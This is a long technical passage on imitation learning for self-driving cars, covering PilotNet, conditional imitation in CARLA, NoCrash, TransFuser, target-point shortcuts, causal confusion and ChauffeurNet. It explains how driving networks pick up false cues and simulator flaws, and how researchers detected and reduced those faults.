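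NVIDIA also had trouble with sunlight when it tuned PilotNet for a public demonstration at the Consumer Electronics Show in Las Vegas in January 2017. The team recorded data on the demonstration course during an unusual rainy spell, and the car drove worse when the sun came out. Then the organizers changed the fencing and banners around the course, and the car failed to stay in its lanes. The engineers collected data in the new conditions, retrained the network on site, and drove hundreds of passengers during the show. The lanes themselves had not changed, so the network had presumably come to rely on the surroundings, as one of Pomerleau's had relied on a ditch.

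### Looking for what the network uses

*Explaining How a Deep Neural Network Trained with End-to-End Learning Steers a Car* (Bojarski, Yeres and colleagues, 2017) presents a way to highlight the parts of an image that a network depends on. Each convolutional layer produces maps of where its detectors respond in the image, and the method averages the maps within each layer. It then enlarges the top layer's average to the size of the layer below, multiplies the two, and repeats this down to the original image. A spot stays bright only if every layer responds strongly there.

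On a marked road, the highlighted areas reassuringly included the lane lines and the lower parts of other cars, but not a crosswalk line that ran across the direction of travel. On streets without markings, the method highlighted parked cars or the grass at the road's edge. In one case, it highlighted a partly hidden construction vehicle of a type that, as far as the team knew, was not in the training data.

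To check that these areas controlled the steering, the team cut the image into two parts and moved each in turn. Moving only the highlighted areas sideways changed the steering almost as much as moving the whole image, while moving only the rest had a much smaller effect. This is better evidence than the pictures alone because it tests how changing the input affects the steering. But the team had first widened the highlighted areas by 30 pixels. Early versions of PilotNet received images only 65 pixels high, so at that size the highlighted part would have included a good deal of ordinary road.

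The method also shows only which parts of an image a network responds to, not whether they are good reasons to steer. When Maanpää and colleagues applied it to one of their own networks, they found that it could highlight strong contrasts unrelated to the road's curve. A highlighted road edge doesn't show how the network would steer if that edge were missing. Testing that requires driving the car on such a road or altering the image.

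### Better simulator scores, worse driving

The NVIDIA group changed PilotNet's output from a steering angle to a trajectory because the same angle produces different paths on different cars and on banked or slippery roads, and does not indicate where the car will be in a few seconds. At first, the training target was the path the human driver had taken.

The group had also built a more elaborate replay simulator, the Augmented Resimulator, and for some years its scores matched the car's performance on the road. In mid-2019, however, as the engineers added data and adjusted the network, the simulated car went farther and farther between failures while the real one became less stable.

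The clue came when some recordings of lane changes accidentally got into the simulator tests. Networks trained only to stay in their lane performed perfect lane changes, because the simulated car was following the recorded driver.

A network could steer well in the simulator and still fail on a real road because the simulator's images were distorted by its assumption that the ground is flat. When the simulated car is exactly where the recording car was, the image needs no alteration. As the simulated car moves to one side, poles lean and other objects warp by an amount that depends on how far it has moved. The same software had made the training images, with labels that steered the car back to the recorded path, so a network could learn to steer in whatever direction made the distortion disappear. This kept the simulated car in its lane, because the human driver had been there, but it was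 useless on a real road, which has no such distortions. Bojarski and colleagues saw the effect even on artificial flat scenes with nothing to lean, which suggests that networks can also use pixel-level traces that people can't see.

The smears in Pomerleau's shifted images had caused a similar fault, but his networks' poor driving on real images exposed it. At NVIDIA, the simulator contained the same false cue as the training data, so networks with the fault scored well in a closed-loop test that should have exposed it. The engineers had made the problem worse by keeping whichever changes raised the simulator score, which they considered a way of optimizing by hand against the simulator.

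They then designed a test for the fault. A person drove the same stretch of the Garden State Parkway twice, once near the left edge of the lane and once near the right. If a network steers by the road, it should take the same position in a simulation built from either recording. If it steers by the distortions, it should lean toward whichever side the human drove on. The score is

$$\text{score} = \frac{1}{2}\left|\frac{y_L-\bar{y}}{h_L}+\frac{y_R-\bar{y}}{h_R}\right|\times 100\%$$

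where *y*<sub>L</sub> and *y*<sub>R</sub> are the network's average distances from the lane center in the two simulations, *ȳ* is the mean of the two, and *h*<sub>L</sub> and *h*<sub>R</sub> are the human's distances. Positions to the left count as positive. Suppose the human drove 0.6 meters to either side, and the network settles 0.4 meters to the left in one simulation and 0.2 meters to the right in the other. Then *ȳ* is 0.1, each fraction is 0.5, and the score is 50%. Subtracting *ȳ* means that a network which always drives a little too far left isn't blamed for copying.

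Networks trained on the drivers' own paths often scored above 50%. The group brought this below 5% by having people mark the lane edges in the recordings and training the network to aim for the line midway between them. Drivers typically wander about 20 centimeters around that line, so an undistorted picture no longer meant that the car was on target. Networks trained this way also drove very well on the road.

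The human driver still chose the lane and collected the images, but PilotNet learned to follow a path based on lines that people drew on the video, which was a large departure from copying the driver. In simulation, it typically stayed within about 20 centimeters of the lane center, measured as root-mean-square distance. Human drivers averaged about 34 centimeters, so a good imitation of them would have strayed farther from the center.

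For a while, the planned path jittered from one frame to the next, and the engineers traced this to wrongly labeled examples. They began running a trained network on each new batch of labeled examples and sending their most experienced labelers the ones where its output differed most from the labels.

The false cue has reappeared in newer simulators. In *Learning to Drive from a World Model*, Goff, Hogan and colleagues (2025) describe work at comma.ai, whose driver-assistance software, openpilot, runs on many ordinary cars. One of their simulators estimates the distance of every point in the image instead of assuming flat ground, but its images still contain flaws that grow with distance from the recorded path, and their policies exploited these flaws. To prevent this, they added random noise to the features that the network extracts from each image. The noise limits the features to roughly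 700 bits of information, which is meant to leave little room for subtle traces of the flaws.

They had a strong reason to keep using such a simulator. A policy trained only on recorded drives passed 5 of 24 tests of settling into a good position in its lane, and 8 of 20 lane-change tests. A policy trained by driving in the simulator passed all 44. The tests took place in a different simulator with computer-drawn scenes, so the second policy could not have passed by exploiting flaws in the simulator it was trained in. However, the policy trained only on recorded drives had a slightly smaller error on recorded drives.

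### Five hundred kilometers of highway

Some of PilotNet's remaining faults came from its small input images. A distant highway exit was barely visible in them, and the planned path sometimes swerved just before an off-ramp. The group began sampling the distant part of the road more finely, which increased the distance between failures in simulation by about half and stopped the swerving in the test car. The group also gave the network separate outputs for staying in the lane, changing lanes and taking either branch of a fork, and a navigation system outside the network chose among them.

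Early versions of PilotNet steered in the center lane of the Garden State Parkway for an average of about 10 kilometers before a person had to take over. By mid-2020 the best version averaged about 500 kilometers on highways. On one trip from Holmdel to North Carolina and back, about 1,300 kilometers with stretches of heavy rain and darkness, the team counted one highway takeover.

The 500-kilometer average applies to divided highways and excludes the places where they split or merge. PilotNet drove with one front camera and no lidar, radar or maps, so its developers caution against comparing the number with most other published results. They argued that hand-designed interfaces between modules lose information, but NVIDIA's *Researching and Developing an Autonomous Vehicle Lane-Following System* describes PilotNet as one component for much larger production systems, where other software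 and sensors would provide the redundancy needed for safety.

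## Following turn commands in simulated cities, from 2017

ALVINN and the early versions of PilotNet followed whatever road they were on, and a person took over to turn onto another one. The camera image largely determines the right steering on an open road, but at a city junction the right action also depends on where the driver wants to go.

Suppose 100 recordings show drivers reaching the same junction. On a scale from −1 to 1, 50 of them steer left at −0.5 and 50 steer right at 0.5. A network that outputs −0.5 matches half the drivers and misses the others by 1, so its average squared error is 0.5. A network that outputs 0 misses every driver by 0.5, so its average squared error is 0.25. No other output does better, so training teaches the network to go straight, which at a T-junction takes the car off the road. If 70 drivers turn left and 30 turn right, the best output is −0.2, a gentler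 left than any of the drivers took.

Training on absolute instead of squared error doesn't solve the problem. With a 70–30 split, the best output is −0.5, the majority's choice. The car makes the turn, but always to the left, and the passenger can't ask for a right.

### Commands as an input or as a switch

The remedy in *End-to-end Driving via Conditional Imitation Learning* (Codevilla, Müller and colleagues, 2017) was to record what the driver intended. Each training example gained a third part, a command *c*, alongside the observation *o* and the action *a*:

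$$\min_{\theta} \sum_i \ell\big(F(o_i, c_i; \theta),\, a_i\big)$$

Here *F* is the network and θ is its adjustable parameters. In the example, the 50 left-turners now carry the command "left" and the 50 right-turners "right", so the network can match both groups with no error. The four commands were to follow the road, or to turn left, turn right or go straight at the next intersection. During recording, the driver pressed a button once the next move was clear, much as a driver signals a turn. When the network drove, a route planner or a passenger supplied the command.

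Codevilla and colleagues compared two ways of building the command into the network. In the first, the network combines the command with image features and the car's speed, but nothing forces it to use the command. In the second, the network has a separate output branch for each command, and the command selects the branch. All the branches share the layers that process the image, but only examples of left turns train the left-turn branch.

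The training data also had to include examples of the driver recovering from drift. Recording with three cameras, an arrangement inspired by NVIDIA's, did not make the policy robust enough, so software added disturbances to the driver's steering for part of the recording time. Each disturbance grew steadily, peaked and faded, pushing the car off its line so that the driver had to bring it back. The training label was the driver's own steering, without the disturbance.

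*CARLA* (Dosovitskiy, Ros and colleagues, 2017) gives settings for the same method. In any second, a disturbance began with a probability of 0.1, lasted between 0.5 and 2 seconds, and peaked at 0.15 on the steering scale. If a push to the right has faded to 0.075 while the driver is steering 0.10 to the left, the car receives −0.025, but the recorded label is −0.10. Pomerleau had rejected deliberate swerving partly because a network would learn the swerves too. Recording only the driver's steering removes that objection, and the recovery steering comes from a person instead of a formula.

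The researchers trained the networks on two hours of human driving in a simulated town, then tested them on 50 routes in that town and 50 in a second town not used for training. They repeated the main comparisons on a one-fifth-scale truck, using two hours of remote-controlled driving in a residential area for training and a route with 14 intersections for testing.

| Network | Routes completed, training town | Routes completed, new town | Truck: turns missed | Truck: interventions per run |
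|---|---|---|---|---|
| No command | 20% | about 25% | – | – |
| Arrow pointing to the destination | 24% | 30% | – | – |
| Command as an input | 78% | 52% | 11% | 2.3 |
| Separate branches | 88% | 64% | 0% | 0.7 |
| Branches, no disturbances in the data | 56% | 22% | 24% | 8.7 |
| Branches, no altered images | 80% | 0% | 73% | 39 |

The driver found recording disturbances exhausting, but they were active in only about 12 of the 120 minutes of simulator data. Including those minutes raised completion from 56% to 88% in the training town. Without random changes to brightness, contrast and sharpness (last row), the network still drove well in the training town but did not finish any routes in the new one. The researchers tested the truck without these changes only once because they did not want to damage it.

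The network that received an arrow pointing to its destination did little better than the one with no command, and it eventually left the road to take a shortcut. In the training town, the network with no command drove 5.8 kilometers between infractions, compared with 2.3 for the branched network. That comparison is misleading because the network with no command had no route to follow and could take the easiest way at each junction.

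### CARLA

These experiments used CARLA, a simulator that some of the same researchers had helped build. Few research groups could afford a self-driving car, and nobody can safely stage a child running into the road. Commercial games had realistic cities but gave researchers little control over them. CARLA was free and open, and it let researchers choose the weather, traffic and cameras. It also gave them the exact position of every car and pedestrian.

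The first version of the CARLA simulator had two small towns, one for training with 2.9 kilometers of road and one for testing with 1.4. Dosovitskiy and colleagues used them to compare a modular pipeline, a conditional imitation network and a network trained by reinforcement learning. On the hardest task, driving a route through a town with cars and pedestrians, the imitation network reached its destination in 83% of attempts in the training town and 38% in the new one. The modular pipeline succeeded in 77% and 24%, and the reinforcement learner in 7% and 2%, although it had practiced for 12 simulated days and the imitation network had learned from only 14 hours of demonstrations. New weather hardly affected the modular pipeline or the imitation network. The researchers attributed the difference between new weather and a new town to the training data, which covered four kinds of weather but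 only one town.

An attempt counted as a success if the car arrived in time, even if it hit something on the way. In the training town, the imitation network hit another car every 3.3 kilometers on average, and the modular pipeline every 16.4 kilometers. Dosovitskiy and colleagues link the weakness of learned drivers in such situations to the training data, which seldom includes braking or swerving for a pedestrian.

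### NoCrash and the limits of more data

*Exploring the Limitations of Behavior Cloning for Autonomous Driving* (Codevilla, López and colleagues, 2019) introduced a stricter benchmark, NoCrash, set in the same two towns. Any collision above a set force ended the attempt and counted as a failure. The benchmark used the same 25 routes with no traffic, moderate traffic and dense traffic. Running a red light did not count as a failure unless it led to a crash.

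The CILRS network kept the separate branches but had a deeper image-processing part, first trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labeled photographs. It also had an extra output that predicted the car's speed, meant to reduce a tendency to stop and never start again. In the new town and new weather, CILRS completed 90% of its routes on the original CARLA test with traffic, but 24% on NoCrash in dense traffic. Even in the training town, it hit a pedestrian in 24% of the dense-traffic attempts and another vehicle in 18%.

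Behavioral cloning should in principle improve with more demonstrations, so Codevilla and colleagues recorded over 400 hours of simulated driving, filtered them down to 100, and trained the same network on subsets of different sizes. These are the completion rates for 10 and 100 hours, averaged over three runs of the benchmark:

| Traffic | Training conditions, 10 h | Training conditions, 100 h | New town and weather, 10 h | New town and weather, 100 h |
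|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 97% | 96% | 91% | 55% |
| Moderate | 83% | 87% | 57% | 43% |
| Dense | 43% | 42% | 25% | 13% |

Increasing the training data from 10 hours to 100 made almost no difference to the network's driving in familiar conditions and made it worse in unfamiliar ones. With the extra data, the network also ran fewer red lights in the training town (27% instead of 47%) but more in the new town and weather (78% instead of 64%).

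The likely reason is that the extra hours contained little that was new. Even at an average of 15 km/h, a car covers 1,500 kilometers in 100 hours, enough to drive every road in the training town about 500 times. The researchers also noticed that the network reacted better to car models and colors that were common in the data. Much of the loss on empty streets came from cars that ran out of time, which the stopping fault explains at least in part. The result also depended on the ImageNet training. Without it, the network had its highest success rates with the full 100 hours, though these were still lower than the pretrained network reached with less data. The experiment shows that hours of driving are a poor measure of how much a network can learn from a dataset, but it didn't test 100 hours spread across 50 different towns.

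The other problem was that the same training procedure produced a different driver each time. Training starts from random connection strengths and presents the examples in random order, and a number called the seed determines both. Codevilla and colleagues trained the network 12 times, changing only the seed. They report that success rates in dense traffic could vary by 38 percentage points with ImageNet training and 42 without it. One of the networks crashed into other vehicles more often than another, which tended to stop for no reason and run out of time. An improvement of a few points in a single training run is therefore weak evidence for a new method. Codevilla and colleagues' own results on the older CARLA test come from the best of five seeds.

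### From human drivers to programs

By 2019, this research had largely stopped using human drivers to collect demonstrations. People supplied all the simulator demonstrations for the 2017 command-following network, a fifth of those for the tests in the CARLA paper, and none of those for NoCrash, where a program did all the driving. The program computed a route, kept to the middle of the lane at 35 km/h, slowed to about 15 km/h in turns, and braked for pedestrians less than 15 meters away. It never changed lanes or overtook.

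Such a program is called a privileged expert because it reads the positions of cars, people and traffic lights directly from the simulator, while the network that copies it must work from sensors. It addresses one of Xu and colleagues' complaints about imitation learning, that demonstrations are costly to collect and often noisy. It also means that the network learns driving rules written by programmers. Those rules are practical in CARLA because the simulator does the perception and the traffic is predictable, so success there is mainly evidence that a network can learn to see and stay on course, and weaker evidence that it can learn human judgment. A privileged expert may also brake for someone hidden behind a van, when nothing in the network's image explains the braking.

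Chen, Zhou and colleagues (2019), in *Learning by cheating*, found a further use for privileged information. They trained two networks in succession:

1. A "cheating" network saw a map from above, drawn from the simulator's own data, with lanes, traffic lights, vehicles and pedestrians. It learned to output waypoints by copying four hours of driving by a scripted autopilot. The researchers shifted the map by up to a meter and rotated it by up to 5 degrees, and moved the target waypoints to match, so that the network learned to return to the lane.
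2. A second network saw only a front camera image, the car's speed and the turn command. It learned to copy the first network.

The second network still has to learn to drive from images by imitation, but its training targets now come from the first network, which can provide targets that a recording can't. At every moment, the first network can give waypoints for all four commands, even for a sudden right turn in the middle of a left turn. It can also supply the correct waypoints wherever the camera network's own mistakes take the car. This is DAgger, with a program doing the laborious work of the human expert.

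Chen and colleagues tested each part of their method on the original CARLA routes in a new town and new weather, without traffic. A camera network that copied the autopilot directly completed 20% of the routes, and one that copied the cheating network completed 16%, so using two stages did not help by itself. Adding corrections in situations the camera network had reached by itself raised the 16% to 64%. Adding answers for all four commands instead raised it to 96%, and adding both raised it to 100%. The 20% baseline is unfairly low because the recordings lacked the kind of disturbances that earlier methods had relied on.

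They also tried the more obvious design, in which one network draws the map from the camera image and another drives by the map. It completed 32% of the same routes, or 62% when the training data included disturbances. The drawn maps looked good on recorded data, but slightly unfamiliar views produced errors that made the driving network fail.

On NoCrash, the camera network completed 85% of the dense-traffic routes in the new town and weather. CILRS completed 67% when Chen and colleagues reran it, compared with 24% in its own paper. They used a later version of CARLA in which pedestrians did not work properly, so the two papers' numbers are not comparable. In the next version, which had new graphics and new pedestrian behavior, their network fell to 39% and the cheating network completed 45%. CARLA's built-in autopilot completed 59%, so even a perfect copy of it would have failed on about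 four routes in ten.

### TransFuser and the score it made familiar

*Learning by cheating* used a single camera, while *TransFuser* (Chitta, Prakash and colleagues, 2022) combined three cameras with lidar. Earlier methods of combining camera and lidar data matched each patch of the image with lidar points from the same place. But at a junction, whether to go may depend on a traffic light in one part of the scene and a car in another. TransFuser therefore uses attention, a method from language processing in which the network learns how much each part of its input should draw on every other part. Using correct answers from the simulator, the network was also trained to estimate distances, label road and vehicles in the image, map the lanes and locate other cars.

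Researchers had come to compare systems on CARLA by a driving score, which is the percentage of the route completed multiplied by a penalty for each infraction: 0.5 for hitting a pedestrian, 0.6 for hitting a vehicle, 0.65 for hitting a fixed object and 0.7 for running a red light. A car that covers 90% of a route, hits one vehicle and runs one red light scores 90 × 0.6 × 0.7, or about 38.

On Longest6, a set of 36 routes in six towns with dense traffic, TransFuser scored 47. A version with cameras alone scored 37, and one that merged the sensors only at the end scored 22. The privileged expert that all three had copied scored 77. TransFuser completed more of each route than the expert, 93% compared with 89%, but it hit other vehicles 2.45 times per kilometer, compared with 0.28 times for the expert. TransFuser's training data included all six towns.

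The expert was a set of short rules. It drove at 4 meters per second, or 3 inside intersections. To decide when to brake, it predicted the path of every vehicle and pedestrian in steps of a twentieth of a second, up to four seconds ahead in intersections and one second elsewhere, assuming that each driver would keep the same steering and pedal positions. If the car's own predicted path met another, it stopped. Because the forecast didn't allow for other drivers to brake, it could wrongly predict that a fast car approaching from behind would hit the expert's car. Chitta and colleagues dealt with this by counting only the front half of the expert's car in the collision check.

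They also had to add rules to the trained network. If the car had not moved for 55 seconds, software made it creep forward for 1.5 seconds, unless the lidar detected something directly ahead.

### The target-point shortcut

TransFuser and its competitors learned from fixed recordings without the shifted images or steering disturbances that earlier systems had needed. They still completed most of the distance on routes of 1.5 kilometers, where covariate shift would be expected to make them fail. In *Hidden Biases of End-to-End Driving Models*, Jaeger, Chitta and Geiger (2023) traced much of this success to the way the route was described.

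The newer systems received target points instead of commands such as "turn left". Target points are map positions along the route, about 30 meters apart on average, each exactly in the middle of the lane. The expert's path always passed through them, so a network could learn to steer toward the next one. When the researchers forced the car out of its lane, into positions missing from the training data, the planned waypoints bent toward the nearest target point and brought the car back to its lane.

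They then trained two versions of TransFuser that differed only in this input. In towns the networks had never seen, the version with target points completed 84% of the route distance and never strayed from the route. The version with turn commands completed 56%, and adding shifted and rotated images to its training did not improve that.

The target points conceal steering errors that would otherwise build up over a long route. A car whose heading is off by half a degree is 26 centimeters off its line after 30 meters, still well inside the lane, and the next target point draws it back to the middle. Without correction, it would be 13 meters off after 1.5 kilometers. The policy's errors still accumulate, but only from one point to the next, so a test on long routes no longer shows whether it has learned to recover by looking at the road. The policy relies on a map that places a point in the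 right lane every 30 meters. CARLA's map does this perfectly, but Jaeger and colleagues caution that real maps and positioning may not.

Heading straight for the next point causes crashes when the point is far away. If it lies around a corner, the network cuts the turn and enters the opposing lane. The 2017 network that left the road on its way to a distant destination failed in much the same way. When the point was 30 meters ahead instead of a kilometer away, heading straight for it usually looked like good lane keeping.

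Jaeger and colleagues reduced this dependence with two changes. TransFuser had averaged its image and lidar features over the whole scene before planning, which discarded most of the information about where things were. Keeping that information cut collisions with fixed objects from 1.04 to 0.55 per kilometer. Adding shifted and rotated views to the training data then reduced them to 0.10. The simulator could render a true image from any position, so these views had none of the distortions that had misled PilotNet.

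### When averaging helps

The same paper found that the junction problem also affected speed. The expert drove only at 29, 18, 7 or 0 km/h, but TransFuser's waypoints implied speeds in between, because the network blended the alternatives when it was uncertain which one applied. For example, it slowed down when approaching a green light that might turn red.

Averaging left and right steering can take the car off the road, but averaging "go" and "stop" gives a cautious speed. The researchers separated steering from speed by having the network output a path without timing, along with a probability for each of four speeds. If it gives 60% to 29 km/h and 40% to a stop, choosing the likelier speed means driving at 29 km/h, while weighting the speeds by their probabilities means driving at about 17 km/h. In tests, choosing the likeliest speed led to 1.25 vehicle collisions per kilometer, and the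 weighted average led to 0.83. The original waypoints, which were unintentionally cautious, led to 0.70.

The finished system, TransFuser++, scored 69 on Longest6, compared with 58 for the best earlier systems and 81 for its own expert. It matched the expert closely except in collisions with other vehicles, which were four times as frequent. In new towns it scored 70, while the expert scored 94. More data helped this time. The score in new towns rose from 54 to 60 when the researchers drove the training routes three times with different traffic, though results varied by about 6 points between training runs. These recordings covered several towns, unlike the 100 hours of data used for NoCrash.

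### What the expert contributes

Part of the progress from TransFuser to TransFuser++ came from improving the expert driver that the network learns to copy. Jaeger and colleagues doubled the expert's normal speed to 8 meters per second, so it needed more room to stop. A fixed safety zone in front of the car would have reached into the opposing lane during turns and caused needless braking, so they made the expert estimate the area it would cover in an emergency stop at its current speed. All these tests took place below 35 km/h with nothing blocking the lanes, so neither the expert nor the network had to steer around obstacles.

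Leaderboard 2.0, a harder version of CARLA's public leaderboard, gave researchers a reason to study the demonstrations themselves. In *Hidden Biases of End-to-End Driving Datasets* (2024), Zimmerlin, Beißwenger and colleagues varied the training data rather than the network design, and found that the expert's driving style significantly affected how well the trained network drove. Their system placed first in the map track and second in the sensors track of the 2024 CARLA Challenge, and set a new best result on Bench2Drive, another set of CARLA routes.

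Zimmerlin and colleagues also examined which recorded frames to train on. They dropped many of the frames where the correct output hadn't changed since the previous ones, which shrank the dataset without losing important information, much as Pomerleau's buffer had kept long straight stretches from crowding out the curves. This worked better than giving extra weight to rare kinds of frames, a common way to balance a dataset, because rarity was a poor guide to a frame's importance in complex data.

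## Causal confusion in driving networks, from 2018

In ordinary driving, most moments are much like the one before. A driver who is braking now will probably still be braking a tenth of a second later. A network can therefore match recordings of driving closely by working out what the car was just doing and continuing it, while largely ignoring the road. This is a common form of causal confusion, in which a network relies on cues that predict the driver's action without causing it. ALVINN's brightness input had made a similar fault likely in 1988, and DAVE's engineers left out a second camera frame because they expected this problem. From 2018, researchers began to measure it and test remedies.

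### A brake light on the dashboard

The standard illustration comes from *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019), which considers two networks of the same design trained on the same drives. The first network's input shows the road and the dashboard, where a light comes on whenever someone presses the brake. The second network's input is the same, but with the dashboard covered. Both match the recorded driver closely, but the first does so by braking when the light is on. That rule is wrong only when the driver presses or releases the pedal, because in between the light already matches what the driver is doing. When the first network controls the car, nobody else presses the pedal, so the light never comes on and the car doesn't brake for a pedestrian. The second network has no light to rely on, so it has to learn to brake when a pedestrian appears.

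The brake light predicts the driver's next action because pressing the pedal turns on the light, and drivers usually keep braking for a while. Every recording of human driving contains this pattern, including the recordings that engineers set aside for testing, so an open-loop test doesn't reveal that a network relies on the light. The pattern breaks only when the network takes over the pedal. More hours of human driving add more examples of the same pattern.

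The two networks are a thought experiment, but de Haan and colleagues produced the effect in five simple tasks: a hill-climbing car, a one-legged simulated robot and three Atari games. They added the previous action to the network's input. In the Atari games, it appeared as a small number in the corner of the screen. Networks with this extra input needed many more demonstrations to perform as well as networks without it, or never matched them. In Pong, the network given the number predicted the expert's moves in new recordings better than the network without it, but played worse.

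They also cite results from Dequan Wang and other researchers on simulated driving in the video game *Grand Theft Auto V*. A network that received the car's recent path predicted recorded driving better than an otherwise identical network that did not. But when it drove in the game, it covered little more than half the distance the other network did, with nearly twice as many collisions and more than twice as many interventions.

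### Why interventions help

The correlations in a recording may not distinguish causes from false cues. In the hill-climbing task, de Haan and colleagues measured how much information each input gave about the expert's action. The two true causes scored 0.38 and 0.71 bits, and the previous action, a false cue, scored 0.65. A standard statistical method measures how much information an input still gives about the action once the situation a moment earlier is known. All three inputs then fell below 0.03 bits, because the car's present position and speed follow almost entirely from its last ones. The method would therefore have identified none of the inputs as a cause.

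An intervention can show whether a driver is responding to the brake light or to the pedestrian. If someone switches the light on or off and leaves the road unchanged, the driver brakes for the pedestrian either way. De Haan and colleagues prove, under mild assumptions, that a policy that correctly predicts the expert's response to all such changes must depend on the same inputs as the expert.

Their method first describes each situation as a list of separate features, *X*. Any of them may be a cause, so *n* features allow 2ⁿ possible sets of causes, which is more than a billion for 30 features. One network learns to act on all of these sets:

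$$a = f(X \odot G,\ G)$$

Here *G* is a list of ones and zeros, and the multiplication ⊙ hides every feature marked zero. During training, each example gets a new random *G*. Afterward, the researchers run the policy with different values of *G* and record the total score for each. A regression then estimates how much each feature helps or hurts. If runs that include feature 7 score much lower on average than runs without it, feature 7 is probably a false cue.

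This method found the true causes within tens of trial runs on the hill-climbing car and the one-legged robot, and the resulting policies scored nearly as well as those that had never seen the previous action. The researchers could also ask the expert for the correct action in situations where policies based on different sets of causes disagreed. This took far fewer questions than DAgger but didn't work for the Atari games.

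Both versions of the method need information that recordings lack, either a score for finished runs or an expert's answers to questions. They also need features that correspond to separate things in the world. Deliberately mixing the three inputs of the hill-climbing task together made the results worse. Separating a street scene into a short list of such features is much harder than doing the same for an image of a ball, two paddles and a number.

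### The car that never starts again

Codevilla and colleagues found causal confusion in driving while testing their networks on NoCrash. They call it the inertia problem, and it develops in four steps:

1. In the training data, a car that is standing still, at a red light for example, almost always stands still in the next frame too.
2. The network receives the car's speed as an input, because a single image doesn't show how fast the car is moving. It learns that zero speed goes with no throttle.
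3. When the network drives, the car stops for a light, for another car or by mistake.
4. The speed is now zero, so the network gives no throttle, and the speed stays at zero. The light turns green in the image, but the input that the network relies on has not changed.

In the recordings, the demonstrator always broke this loop by pressing the accelerator. If a car waits for 30 seconds and the computer records ten frames per second, the action changes in one frame out of about 300. A network that always repeats the previous action is wrong in only that frame, or 0.3% of the time.

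Wen, Lin and colleagues (2021), in *Keyframe-Focused Visual Imitation Learning*, turn this into a rough condition for when training will favor copying. Let ε be the share of frames in which the action can't be predicted from earlier actions, and suppose that a copying policy has an error of 1 on each of these frames and 0 on the rest. Its average error is then ε. A policy that drives well also has some average error *E* on the recordings, because scenes are complicated and demonstrators are inconsistent. Training prefers copying whenever

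$$E > \varepsilon$$

If the action changes unpredictably in 1% of frames (ε = 0.01) and a good driver's average error is 0.02, a policy that copies the previous action has a lower error than the good driver. Ten times as many hours of the same kind of driving would not change ε. Wen and colleagues acknowledge that the argument isn't fully rigorous, since some other policy might drive well and have a smaller error than the copier.

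Codevilla and colleagues attributed a failed attempt to inertia if the car had stood still without throttle for at least eight seconds before time ran out. The share of these failures grew as they added training data, as would be expected if the additional hours were mostly repetition.

CILRS reduced the network's dependence on its speed input by adding an output that predicted speed from the image. To make this prediction, the image-processing layers had to pick up visual signs of how fast the car should be going, such as free space, curves and traffic lights. In a new town and new weather, the share of completed routes rose from 66% to 90% on empty streets, from 54% to 56% in moderate traffic and from 13% to 24% in dense traffic. Some cars still stopped and never restarted. TransFuser handled the same kind of behavior with a hand-written rule that made a car creep forward after 55 seconds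 without moving.

### ChauffeurNet

Waymo, the self-driving company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, had far more data than the simulator researchers, and its data came from real roads. In *ChauffeurNet*, Bansal, Krizhevsky and Ogale (2018) trained a network on about 26 million examples, equal to 60 days of continuous driving. They left out highways. They also left out long stops, which would have supplied many of the frames that make a network more likely to stay stopped.

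The network received an overhead picture of an 80-by-80-meter area instead of camera images. Engineers drew the picture from the output of Waymo's perception software, which had already found the lanes, traffic lights and other road users. Separate layers showed the road map, the lights, the speed limits, the intended route, the car itself and other road users as boxes. Another layer showed the car's own positions over the last eight seconds as a trail of dots. The network produced a trajectory of ten waypoints covering the next two seconds, and a conventional controller followed it. Imitation therefore replaced only the planning stage of a modular pipeline.

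The trail of dots can mislead a network in the same way as the brake light. Bansal and colleagues warn that a network may learn to stop for a stop sign only if the trail shows that the car is already slowing down. When such a network drives, the car never starts to slow down. To prevent this, they erased all of the trail except the car's current position in half of the training examples, a technique they call past motion dropout.

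A network trained only on human demonstrations stopped for stop signs and red lights and followed its lane in simulation. It failed in less routine situations, so the engineers added three things to the demonstrations.

The first was artificial disturbance. They moved the car up to half a meter in each direction from its recorded position, turned it by up to 60 degrees, and fitted a smooth path back to where the driver had gone. Because the input was a drawing, software could redraw it exactly from the new position, without the leaning poles that had misled PilotNet. These examples counted a tenth as much as real ones, so the network wouldn't learn to swerve.

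The second addition was a set of penalties for bad outcomes. For collisions, the penalty was

$$L_{\text{collision}} = \frac{1}{WH}\sum_{x}\sum_{y} B_k(x,y)\,\mathrm{Obj}_k(x,y)$$

where *W* and *H* are the width and height of the picture in pixels, *B*ₖ is the network's estimate of the probability that the car will cover a pixel at waypoint *k*, and Objₖ is 1 if another road user is there at that time and 0 if not. A similar penalty applied to pixels off the road, and another to straying from the driver's path whatever the speed. The disturbances made the penalties useful. Waymo's drivers had not crashed in the recordings, so a network that stayed close to their paths would hardly ever have triggered the collision penalty. Some of the disturbed paths ran into other cars or off the road, and they kept the penalties active throughout training.

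Finally, in a randomly chosen half of the examples, training did not compare the network's positions, heading and speed with the driver's. It used only the penalties, including the one for straying from the driver's path, and two related prediction tasks. Bansal and colleagues call this imitation dropout.

ChauffeurNet compares five versions of its driving network in simulation, making one addition at a time and running 20 variations of each situation. When a parked car partly blocked the road, every version except the final one hit it about half the time, and the version without any of the three additions sometimes got stuck behind it. The final version collided in 10% of the variations, some of which began too fast for the car to steer around the obstacle. When the car started away from the lane center near a bend, the version without additions never recovered. All the versions trained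 on disturbances recovered at the lower starting speeds, and the two that gave imitation the least weight recovered every time.

The final version did not do best in every test. Behind a slow car, at the two highest closing speeds, it tried to pass too aggressively and grazed the left edge of the road. A version that simply halved the weight on imitation did better there. The comparison also can't isolate the effect of erasing the trail, because all five versions included it.

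The version without additions had smaller displacement errors than the final network on 10,000 recorded examples of ordinary driving, even though it drove much worse. Bansal and colleagues also put the final network in a real car in place of the usual planner, and their videos show it stopping at stop signs and making turns. They concluded that it was not yet fully competitive with conventional motion planning, and that learning to handle rare and highly interactive situations would probably require practice in simulation, perhaps with reinforcement learning.

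### Making it harder to copy

Removing past frames from a network's input removes useful information along with the false cue. A single frame doesn't show a pedestrian who stepped behind a van a second ago, or how fast other cars are moving. Chuan Wen of Tsinghua University and several groups of coauthors looked for ways to let a network use past frames without copying past actions.

Wen, Lin and colleagues (2020), in *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories*, call the fault the copycat problem. They point out that two successive observations are often enough for a network to work out the last action, even without a speed reading or a trail of dots. To detect copying, they trained a small network to predict a policy's next action from its previous nine. On six simulated robots, the cloned policies were always more predictable than the experts they learned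 from. For the one-legged robot, the prediction error for the clone was an eighth of the error for the expert.

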